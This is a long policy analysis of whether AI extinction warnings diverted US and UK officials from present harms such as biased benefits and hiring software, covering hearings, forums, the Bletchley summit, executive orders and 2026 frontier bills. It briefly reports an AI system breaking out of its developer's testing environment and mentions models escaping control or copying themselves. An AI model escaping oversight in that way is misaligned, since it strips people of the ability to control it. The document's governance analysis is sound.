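That exchange is some evidence against the idea that an executive was steering legislators toward human extinction as a topic. Altman had the chance to do so and didn't take it, and the senator had understood a warning about human survival as a warning about jobs. Late in the hearing, Marcus remarked that they had hardly talked about long-term risk. Altman agreed that "we spent most of the time today on current risks", called this appropriate, and asked that they also make time for the dangers of more capable systems. The hearing took place two weeks before the extinction statement, so it cannot show how senators would have reacted to the statement.

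The critics' best evidence from the hearing is how senators responded to the proposed remedies. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI according to their risk. Companies would have to assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public, and existing regulators would enforce the rules. She warned against slowing down action on "real risks right now" and said that a company that discriminates in hiring or lending is already responsible, whether or not it used an AI tool. Her proposal was much closer than Altman's to what Bender later asked of the House. Senator Lindsey Graham cut her off several times because she would not endorse a new agency, and Hirono told her that looking at uses would probably not be enough. Both senators received Altman's plan more warmly. If Congress had acted on those reactions, it might have created an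 agency for advanced models before requiring companies to test hiring tools.

But others besides Altman wanted an agency. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter and runs no AI laboratory, proposed a cabinet-level body and a safety review like the one for new drugs. Senator Peter Welch, who had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before while in the House, wanted an agency to protect privacy and intellectual property and to deal with bias and disinformation. Graham wanted one to protect consumers. He compared AI to a faulty ladder, whose maker can be sued, and to a nuclear plant, which nobody may build without a license.

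Some senators were suspicious of creating a new agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Blumenthal warned that without money and scientific expertise, a new agency's staff would be no match for the companies' scientists. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend people.

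That offer, and the private meetings with Altman that Blumenthal and Booker mentioned, show the kind of access that few benefits claimants have. The Senate Judiciary Committee also printed material from groups that did not testify. One report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for rights-based AI rules, fills more than 1,200 pages of the record, but its inclusion does not mean senators considered it.

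### Nine forums, one on doomsday

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced a series of private "Insight Forums" to prepare the Senate for legislation. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, recorded who attended and what they discussed, as far as participants disclosed it.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening session | 22 |
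| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending, hiring and health care | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | December 6 | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 |

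The third to seventh forums dealt mainly with present harms and had 84 of the 165 places, about half. The doomsday forum had about a tenth. This division is rough, because the workforce session also considered jobs that AI might eliminate in the future and the doomsday session also covered deepfakes. Even so, extinction did not displace the other subjects from Schumer's program. Critics would have to argue that, without the warnings, present harms would have received more than five sessions, and there is no evidence in the record of a plan for more.

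Heads of AI companies were most prominent at the opening session, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. More than 65 senators listened but were not allowed to ask questions. About 60 percent of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. Participants reported discussing deepfakes in elections, high-risk applications, the workforce, national security and privacy.

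Schumer opened the doomsday forum by asking each guest to give, in 30 seconds or less, a "p(doom)", the probability that AGI leads to disaster, and a matching "p(hope)". Only two of the 17 guests worked for leading developers of frontier models, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI. Most of the guests who had campaigned about existential risk worked elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are professors, and Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Russell told Miller that several guests put the probability of doom at zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. He was surprised that senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk. Russell is a party to the dispute, and outsiders can't check his account because the session was private.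 If he is roughly right, most of the guests with a financial interest in AI played down the danger.

The session also covered present harms. Okezue Bell, whose organization Fidutam works on responsible technology, said that one of the most contentious issues was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. Many guests argued that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger disasters later. According to Miller's list, only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of the session, compared with five for the national security session later that day.

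One of the four hosts was Senator Martin Heinrich, whose office had taken on a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy. If that placement influenced the forums, its visible effect was limited to one of the nine sessions.

Commercial influence was easier to see in sessions that had nothing to do with extinction. At the national security forum, two civil-society groups and one union were outnumbered by technology and defense companies, many of which urged the government to "make big bets on AI". Several participants said the head of the face recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of the speaking time at the forum on high-impact uses. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, wanted to say more there about discrimination by banks but ran out of time, because 16 guests shared two hours. Time was scarce, as the critics' argument about limited attention requires, but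 the time for a longer session on lending could have come from the forums on innovation or national security as easily as from the one on doomsday.

### The roadmap and its shadow

In May 2024 Schumer and his three co-hosts published their conclusions as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains many passages on present harms. The four senators wrote that civil rights and consumer protection laws need to apply to AI consistently, supported a comprehensive privacy law, and suggested that committees consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior. They mentioned "doomsday scenarios" once, in the introduction. They encouraged committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and develop a policy to match. They also asked for a framework to decide when developers should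 have to test advanced models before release.

The senators' document contained nothing binding on either kind of risk, so the two were equal in legal force, deadlines and enforcement. Nearly every recommendation "encourages" a committee to "consider" or "explore" something, and none calls for Altman's licensing agency. The document is more specific about money, with the senators wanting spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible.

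The roadmap takes its $32 billion figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, not from extinction warnings. Schumer told reporters after the innovation forum in October 2023 that it was "the minimum number that was talked about", The Hill reported, but the commission had published its final report in March 2021, two years before the pause letter. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission and attended two of Schumer's forums. He does seem to have influenced the roadmap's largest number, but his argument was about competition with China.

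Civil-society groups' reactions to the Senate roadmap were almost uniformly negative, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, and the harshest came from advocates of civil rights and economic justice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained in *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* that the senators had not acknowledged well-documented harms and so had no policies to address them. The criticism about policies is fairer than the one about acknowledgment, since the roadmap names several such harms but doesn't require any action on them. Schumer replied that the document was only ever meant to inform the committees that would write legislation, Lawfare reported.

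Five days after the roadmap came out, 53 organizations and individual advocates released a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which Friends of the Earth wrote with a dozen other groups. It lists 206 sources on subjects such as racial justice, immigration, labor and poverty as evidence that Congress already knew enough to act. The signers include Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Zephyr Teachout, who have all criticized talk of extinction.

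Its executive summary does not mention extinction. Friends of the Earth and the other groups blame the closed-door meetings, the industry's spending, and its share of the guests, which they put at 41 percent. They report that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in the previous year, and that Schumer had accepted more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the technology sector. They also recall that in 2022 Schumer declined to bring antitrust bills against large technology companies to a vote, despite broad support. This last example matters for the distraction hypothesis because it came before the warnings. As a Senate leader, Schumer was already holding back bills the industry disliked, so he did not need warnings about rogue AI to do it again.

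These facts establish access and motive, but they do not show that a particular company changed a particular passage, and 41 percent is a minority of the guests. Still, the shadow report's explanation for the weak roadmap, lobbying and enthusiasm for innovation, fits the document better than distraction by existential risk does.

### Downing Street and the frontier taskforce

Developers seem to have influenced officials more directly in Britain. On May 24, 2023, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the joint statement Downing Street published, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". British newspapers noted that the prime minister's office had not publicly acknowledged an existential risk from AI before. Within three weeks, Sunak had announced that Britain would host a summit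 on AI safety and that the three companies would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research.

That sequence supports the critics less than it seems to, because of what the government had done earlier. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government promised to take seriously the long-term risk of AGI whose goals do not match people's. On April 24, 2023, a month before the meeting, ministers announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which products such as ChatGPT are built. They emphasized building British capability and adopting the technology safely. The meeting therefore cannot explain the funding, but it may help explain why the taskforce's purpose later narrowed. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and directed it to evaluate the risks of the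 most advanced models. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

The government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor rather than the head of a laboratory, to lead it. That April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race toward "God-like AI". He had also invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, so he is hard to classify as either an industry voice or a campaigner.

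Existing regulators, such as those for privacy, equality and financial services, were responsible for dealing with present harms. In a white paper of March 29, 2023, the government had asked them to apply five principles, including fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions, but it gave them no new powers and did not require them to follow the principles. Ministers had settled on this approach well before Sunak met the three executives, and the white paper came out only a week after the pause letter, too soon for the letter to have shaped it. In February 2024 the government added £10 million to help regulators develop expertise and tools for AI. A House of Commons committee later judged that sum insufficient.

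New money for frontier models was therefore ten times the new money for regulators, and arrived nine months earlier. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the regulators already had budgets and staff, some of whom worked on AI, while the taskforce had to start from nothing and needed expensive computing power. The £100 million was also new spending, and there is no sign that ministers took it from the regulators. Any diversion caused by the warnings would therefore be of money that the regulators might otherwise have received. But the government had chosen a light approach to regulation before the warnings reached Downing Street, so it is at least as likely that the regulators would have received the same £10 million or less without the warnings.

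### Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. In September, the government had said the summit would focus on frontier AI, along with some narrower systems that have dangerous capabilities. It would address two kinds of risk, misuse (for example, to make biological weapons) and loss of control. The organizers acknowledged wider harms such as bias and misinformation, but said they were leaving them aside because other national and international forums, including the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already dealing with them.

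More than 100 organizations and individuals rejected that reasoning in an open letter to Sunak on October 30. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wrote that it had marginalized the people AI affects most, such as workers fired by an algorithm and loan applicants whom software had unfairly profiled because of their identity or postal code. They also objected that a few large companies were gaining even more power and influence.

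The organizers had a point about the other forums. The Council of Europe was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the OECD had agreed on principles for AI in 2019. No comparable forum existed for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. A two-day meeting also needs a manageable subject. But the other forums could not offer the attention of ministers from around the world and the heads of the leading laboratories at the same time, as Sunak's summit could, so a union that wanted a rule against dismissal by algorithm had much less to gain from an OECD working group.

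Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety in particular. If nobody had been talking about existential risk, the most likely alternative was probably no summit, rather than a summit on hiring software. In that case, the letter's signatories lost a chance to be heard at an event that would not otherwise have existed. That is a real grievance, but it doesn't show that present harms got less attention than before.

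The guest list was more varied than readers of the letter might expect. The government listed about 40 companies and industry groups, and slightly more universities, research institutes and civil-society organizations combined. The AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which all work on present harms, attended alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. British trade unions were absent, however, and inviting an organization does little to advance its concerns if the program leaves them out.

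On the summit's first day, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered frontier AI's effects on society, including elections, bias, crime and inequality. The published summary of that session called current frontier AI an existential threat to democracy, human rights and fairness. The participants used the summit's own vocabulary to argue that their subject belonged at the center of the agenda.

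Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories say that AI already poses significant risks in daily life, and that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy need attention. They welcome efforts to deal with these matters in existing forums. Further on, they warn that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the text.

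The governments agreed to more follow-up work on frontier models than on bias and privacy. For frontier models, they set out a joint agenda of identifying shared risks, building scientific understanding of them and developing policies in response, including testing tools and more transparency from developers. They also planned further summits and a scientific report led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. For bias and privacy, they recognized a need but pointed to efforts elsewhere. The declaration is not binding, so it gave frontier risks more follow-up work than present harms, but no law. That advantage is smaller than a law would be, but it can accumulate, since officials who meet every few months to discuss one subject will tend to know more about it.

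### Harris's other meaning of existential

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. She accepted that AI could endanger the existence of humanity through cyberattacks or biological weapons, but said that other threats were already doing harm and also felt existential to many people. She described an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased face recognition.

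Harris was using "existential" in a different sense, so her remark doesn't show how an official should divide her time between threats to a family and threats to humanity. But politically, the speech did the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Existential risk had attracted attention that gave Harris an audience, and she used it to talk about a canceled health plan. She also announced an American AI safety institute and draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI, which together covered both present harms and existential risk.

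Harris had met Altman and Amodei too, at the White House on May 4, along with the heads of Google and Microsoft. Three weeks later Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The two politicians still ended up with different agendas, so access to executives does not seem to be enough to set a government's agenda. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, largely about present harms, in October 2022, and some of its staff had spent years on the subject. That seems a better explanation for what Harris said. It also suggests that a warning does more to shape an agenda where officials have no strong plans of their own.

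### Executives who called it a distraction

Some company leaders brought the opposite message to the same officials. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said around the time of the summit that speculative and futuristic predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, told *The Guardian* days before the summit that doomsday scenarios were a distraction from nearer risks such as large-scale misinformation. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group lists Clegg as a guest at its opening forum and Gomez as a guest at its forum on innovation.

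Clegg and Gomez called extinction talk a distraction, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the industry promoted fear of extinction to protect itself. But they had commercial reasons to say so, much as Altman may have had commercial reasons to ask for licenses. Meta lets outsiders download many of its models, and a licensing requirement for powerful models could have ended that. Cohere was smaller than OpenAI and sold mainly to businesses, so costly licensing might have hurt it more than its larger competitors. We therefore can't tell from an executive's interests which message is manipulative.

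Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, had feared that the large laboratories would use future risks to turn senators against openly released models. He told Miller that some people had done so, possibly out of self-interest. But he was surprised that the forum on privacy and liability was much less divided over open models than the public debate was. If the large laboratories had been setting the agenda, their influence might be expected to show in that session.

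Critics can still make the narrower charge that three laboratories, rather than the industry as a whole, pushed officials toward frontier risks. This fits Britain fairly well but fits the Senate poorly, because senators eventually produced a long list of concerns and a request for money, and imposed no new duties on anyone. Meta had at least as much reason to be pleased with that result as OpenAI, which had asked for a licensing agency and did not get one.

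### Developers, academics and campaigners

In a speech on October 26, 2023, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement almost in full, which directly links a warning to an official's words. But a nonprofit issued the statement, and both academics and the three executives he had met in May signed it. Sunak attributed it to leading AI experts. He might have ignored it if only the executives had signed, or if only professors had signed and no company had confirmed their warnings. The speech doesn't show which signatures persuaded him, and it may have been the combination.

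The people giving the warnings are a little easier to tell apart by what they asked for. Many campaigners and academics wanted a pause in training more powerful models. Altman opposed one at the Senate hearing, Blumenthal and Booker dismissed it as unrealistic, and Sunak said in his October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. The British government did adopt testing by a public body, with access that the companies granted voluntarily. Bengio and Russell had also called for testing, but wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous model. Officials thus accepted only the part of the warning that would not constrain developers.

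That pattern is the strongest sign in the record that developers influenced officials, though it concerns how officials addressed frontier risks more than why they chose to focus on them. But a government that wanted to attract AI investment, as Sunak's did, would have preferred voluntary testing to a pause without any prompting from Altman. The companies also had an advantage that didn't depend on lobbying, since without a law only they could let anyone examine their models.

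Better evidence may exist outside the public record. The Senate forums were closed, Blumenthal and Booker did not say what Altman had told them in private, and Downing Street published only a short statement about the meeting in May. Drafts of the summit's scope, with officials' comments, would show whether bias was ever on the program and, if so, who asked to remove it.

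## What American federal commitments, orders and bills cover

In July 2023, about seven weeks after the extinction statement, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Three months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In September 2026, President Trump signed a much shorter agreement with six companies, and by December members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier models. The 2023 texts cover both present harms and catastrophic risks, while the 2026 texts deal almost entirely with frontier models.

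### The commitments of July 2023

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. They promised to test their models before release, share information about dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change.

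Bias comes up in three of the eight promises. The companies agreed to have models tested for discrimination, as well as for the ability to help with weapons or to copy themselves, and to discuss effects on fairness in their public reports. In the seventh promise, they agreed to prioritize research on societal risks, including harmful bias and threats to privacy. That promise is the closest the document comes to a provision on present harms, but it has no budget or deadline, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

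The promises about catastrophic risk were more specific than those about present harms, since the companies listed the abilities they would test for, but they had no more legal force. Nobody had the job of checking either kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can sue a company for deceiving customers with a false public promise. Such a case is easier to bring over a promise to run a test than over a promise to prioritize a field of research.

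The commitments also covered fewer products than their language suggests. Promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful than any then on the market. The promise to test for discrimination, for example, would not have covered hiring software built on an older model.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed that they were keeping the commitments. The companies averaged about half of the available points overall, but only 17 percent on protecting models from theft. Companies have reasons not to publish details of their security, so their actual practices may be better than the scores suggest. Still, the scores don't show that companies took a voluntary promise more seriously because it concerned catastrophic risk.

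### Executive Order 14110

The order Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was much broader, with sections on security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Researchers at Stanford counted 150 requirements in it, nearly all addressed to federal agencies.

The main exception concerned frontier models. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the finished model, and share test results for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. Someone who willfully ignores such a demand can face a $10,000 fine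 or a year in prison.

Most of the provisions on present harms worked differently:

| Subject | Who had to act | What they had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Companies above the threshold | Report plans, security and test results | 90 days for Commerce to impose the duty |
| Benefits software used by states and cities | Health and agriculture departments | Publish a plan and guidance | 180 days |
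| AI in the workplace | Labor Department | Publish principles that employers could adopt | 180 days |
| Screening of tenants | Housing department | Publish guidance | 180 days |
| Hiring by federal contractors | Labor Department | Publish guidance on discrimination | 365 days |
| AI in criminal justice | Justice Department | Report to the president | 365 days |
| Mortgage lending | Two financial regulators | Consider requiring tests for bias | None |
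| Federal agencies' own AI | Budget office, then most agencies | Write safeguards, then follow them | 150 days for the rules |

The table largely confirms the critics' suspicion. The frontier provision put a duty on companies, while the provisions on hiring, housing and lending mainly gave agencies documents to write. Guidance has some value because employers and landlords can learn from it how the government interprets laws that already bind them. The Labor Department, for example, had to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay for every hour worked. But an employer who ignored the guidance and broke no existing law faced no penalty.

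The imbalance is partly due to the limits of presidential power. Biden needed a statute to impose a duty on private employers. The Defense Production Act let him require reports on frontier models, but no law let him order every employer to audit its hiring software. He had more power over companies that sell to the government, but he asked only for guidance there, which critics can fairly treat as a choice.

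The duty on frontier developers was also light. They had to report test results, but the order did not require them to run tests or hold back a model that did badly. No model on the market in October 2023 was publicly known to exceed the threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of it. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

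### The rules for agencies

The strictest requirements to come out of the order concerned present harms. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which gave federal agencies until December 1 to adopt safeguards for any AI that affected people's rights or safety. An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

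If a system affected rights, the agency had to assess its risks, test it under realistic conditions and look for unequal effects on different groups. The agency also had to consult the people affected, tell individuals when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to have a person reconsider it. The budget office presumed that certain uses affected rights, including deciding who is eligible for benefits and detecting benefit fraud.

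These rules would clearly have covered software like the Dutch childcare system if a federal agency had run it. The agency would have had to check whether families of foreign nationality received higher scores, and a falsely accused parent could have sought human review. The rules also called for staff with enough training to interpret a system's output.

A federal agency therefore had to stop using untested benefits software, while a company could carry on with an untested frontier model. But the memorandum let each agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard by finding that it would seriously impede important work, and it let the budget office extend the deadline by up to a year. Intelligence agencies were exempt, and the rules did not bind private employers, landlords or the states, which run much of the American benefits system.

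Neither half of the order came with money, because only Congress can appropriate it. In March 2024 Congress allowed the new AI safety institute up to $10 million, less than a tenth of what Britain had announced for its taskforce. Agencies had to pay for most of the work on bias and benefits from their existing budgets. If extinction warnings had drawn large federal sums to frontier safety at the expense of present harms, the shift should be visible in this funding, and it is not.

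### How people who work on present harms received the order

In August 2023 a group of civil-rights and technology-policy organizations urged Biden to make the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* binding on federal agencies. The budget office's rules later did much of what they wanted, while the extinction statement was still recent news.

The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the attention to civil rights but objected that Biden had postponed limits on AI in policing and national security. The table supports the complaint about policing, where the order mainly called for a report a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Rishi Bommasani the day after the order appeared, focused on whether it would restrict openly released models. They thought it was good news on paper for people who favor openness, because Biden had not required developers to get licenses.

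Biden's order got a much warmer reception than civil-society groups later gave the Senate roadmap. Biden gave agencies deadlines, while the senators encouraged committees to consider things. This explains the difference better than the inclusion of frontier models, which cannot account for it because both documents mention bias and catastrophic risk. The order also fits Narayanan's later view that the AI ethics and AI safety coalitions had benefited from each other, since both got provisions they wanted.

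Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended its instructions on civil rights and removed the basis for the reporting duty.

### The accord of September 2026

The next large White House agreement with AI companies, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came on September 29, 2026, three weeks after Coxon's posts. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

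The four steps resemble the layers of a financial audit:

- Each company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- Staff inside the company get enough authority to oversee the models and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board reviews what the internal and external auditors find.

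None of the steps concerns discrimination, working conditions or personal data. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended. An auditor might still come across a biased model while checking a company's controls, but the finding is unlikely to matter under that standard. The Dutch benefits software could have passed such an audit, since the authorities had meant it to use nationality.

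The accord has no more legal force than the commitments of 2023. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could act. He did not mention the FTC, the agency best placed to punish a broken promise to consumers. He also suggested a board of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise. House Speaker Mike Johnson told Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) that the accord was a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

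Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House task force later told frontier developers to hire their external auditors by December 31. The companies choose and hire the auditors, which may limit how rigorous the auditors are. Rugaber and colleagues note that some of the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord includes a line that it may make sense over time to write the steps into law.

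The accord is weak evidence that extinction warnings produced self-regulation, because an administration friendly to the companies and opposed to new rules would probably have preferred it anyway. Trump had promised earlier that day never to stifle the technology, and he had political reasons to side with the industry. Brockman and his wife, for instance, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, The Straits Times reports. Still, the accord might look much the same if frontier companies had used the warnings to obtain weak rules. Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown, came away with a promise of audits and said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

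The White House meeting that day addressed one present grievance, local opposition to data centers. Trump said the executives had agreed to win over communities that oppose them by giving money to local schools or working to reduce energy costs. Data centers had become a problem for both parties five weeks before an election. Nobody at the meeting offered anything comparable to people harmed by software used in benefits or hiring decisions, who are more scattered than a data center's neighbors.

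### The House report that Johnson called obsolete

Johnson also told reporters that the ideas in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" because the technology had advanced and consensus had proved "elusive", according to Duball. A task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published that report in December 2024. It was one of the few recent documents in which members of both parties agreed on anything about AI and civil rights.

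The task force warned that improper use of AI could violate laws and deprive people of important rights. It recommended that people be involved in highly consequential decisions to catch and correct a system's errors, that agencies guard against discriminatory uses, and that existing regulators get the expertise to deal with AI in their own fields. It also wanted Congress to look at how people affected by an AI decision could learn about it. On work, it mainly emphasized education and training, but also recommended watching how labor laws and worker protections apply as employers adopt AI.

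Progress in AI is a poor reason to discard these recommendations. A tenant rejected by software needs to know that, whether the model dates from 2024 or 2026. Some of the task force's technical findings may well be out of date, and better models may make human review harder, but that would call for a different kind of review rather than none. Johnson's second reason is more plausible, because an old bipartisan report has little political use if members of Congress can no longer agree on the subject.

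He set aside a report with a civil-rights chapter on the day he endorsed an accord on frontier models. His remark is not clear evidence of diversion, because he dismissed the report's proposals in general without singling out civil rights, and he gave no sign that he had intended to act on that chapter before the alarm in September.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists about 45 sections, 22 of them on education and the workforce.

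Most of the workforce sections would have produced surveys, forecasts, grants and studies, but one would have added to the duties of employers, who by law must already give 60 days' notice before many mass layoffs. They would have had to disclose when AI was a substantial factor, estimate what share of the lost jobs was due to it, and describe any retraining they had offered. Other sections would have raised penalties for fraud committed with AI and protected employees who reported violations of AI law. The draft contained no provision on biased decisions in hiring, housing or benefits.

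The frontier sections had more money and stronger enforcement. The draft authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had taken over from the AI safety institute set up under Biden. Developers faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft also protected the auditors it relied on from lawsuits by anyone who suffered a loss from a model they had audited.

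In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two other members from each party. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill covers frontier safety and omits the draft's layoff notices and fraud penalties.

This is the clearest case in the four sets of texts of present concerns dropping out between versions. On the day the bill was introduced, one sponsor, Erin Houchin, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The breakout probably did not cause the sponsors to split the draft, because the bill's text is dated July 22, one day before its introduction, and a long bill with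 three tiers of companies takes more than a few days to write. It may have helped them win support for the bill.

The committee system in Congress offers a more ordinary explanation. Each House committee controls certain subjects, so a bill that covers many subjects can stall in any of several committees. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A bill with layoff notices and criminal penalties would normally have gone to the labor and judiciary committees as well. The sponsors may have dropped those parts to move faster, but that would still mean they chose to advance frontier safety first.

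### What counts as a catastrophe

The July bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used. The heaviest duties applied to companies that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that version from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers had to publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest also had to give a licensed outside organization continuing access to their records.

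These duties concerned *catastrophic risk*, which the bill defined as the risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The damage also had to result from a model helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The Dutch scandal would not have qualified under the bill because the software was far too small, the harm built up over years, and a family that loses its benefits has not suffered property damage in the ordinary sense. A frontier model that wrongly rejected a million job applicants would not qualify either. The bill counts only single incidents, so it also excludes the risk described in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms together weaken society.

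Even within its subject, the July version was weaker than its penalties suggest. It assigned most of the work to a new official in the Commerce Department, who had 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill set up this official's office in a single line of its definitions. A present-harm provision might reasonably be judged weak if nobody had the staff to enforce it, and this bill should be judged by the same standard.

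### The three bills in December

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally attached to it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. On December 2, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

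| | September accord | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed, voluntary | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Federal safety standard | None | No binding standard | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Who examines models | Auditors the companies hire | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
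| Can the government stop a model? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which makes them much stricter than the accord. MONITOR comes closest to the license that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on the pace of development, because it would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people in charge of AI research. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

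Their main provisions cover the testing and control of advanced models. None would give a benefits claimant a right to appeal or require an employer to check a hiring tool for discrimination. A company could satisfy a federal evaluator that its model will not escape and then sell that model to a landlord who uses it to reject tenants unfairly.

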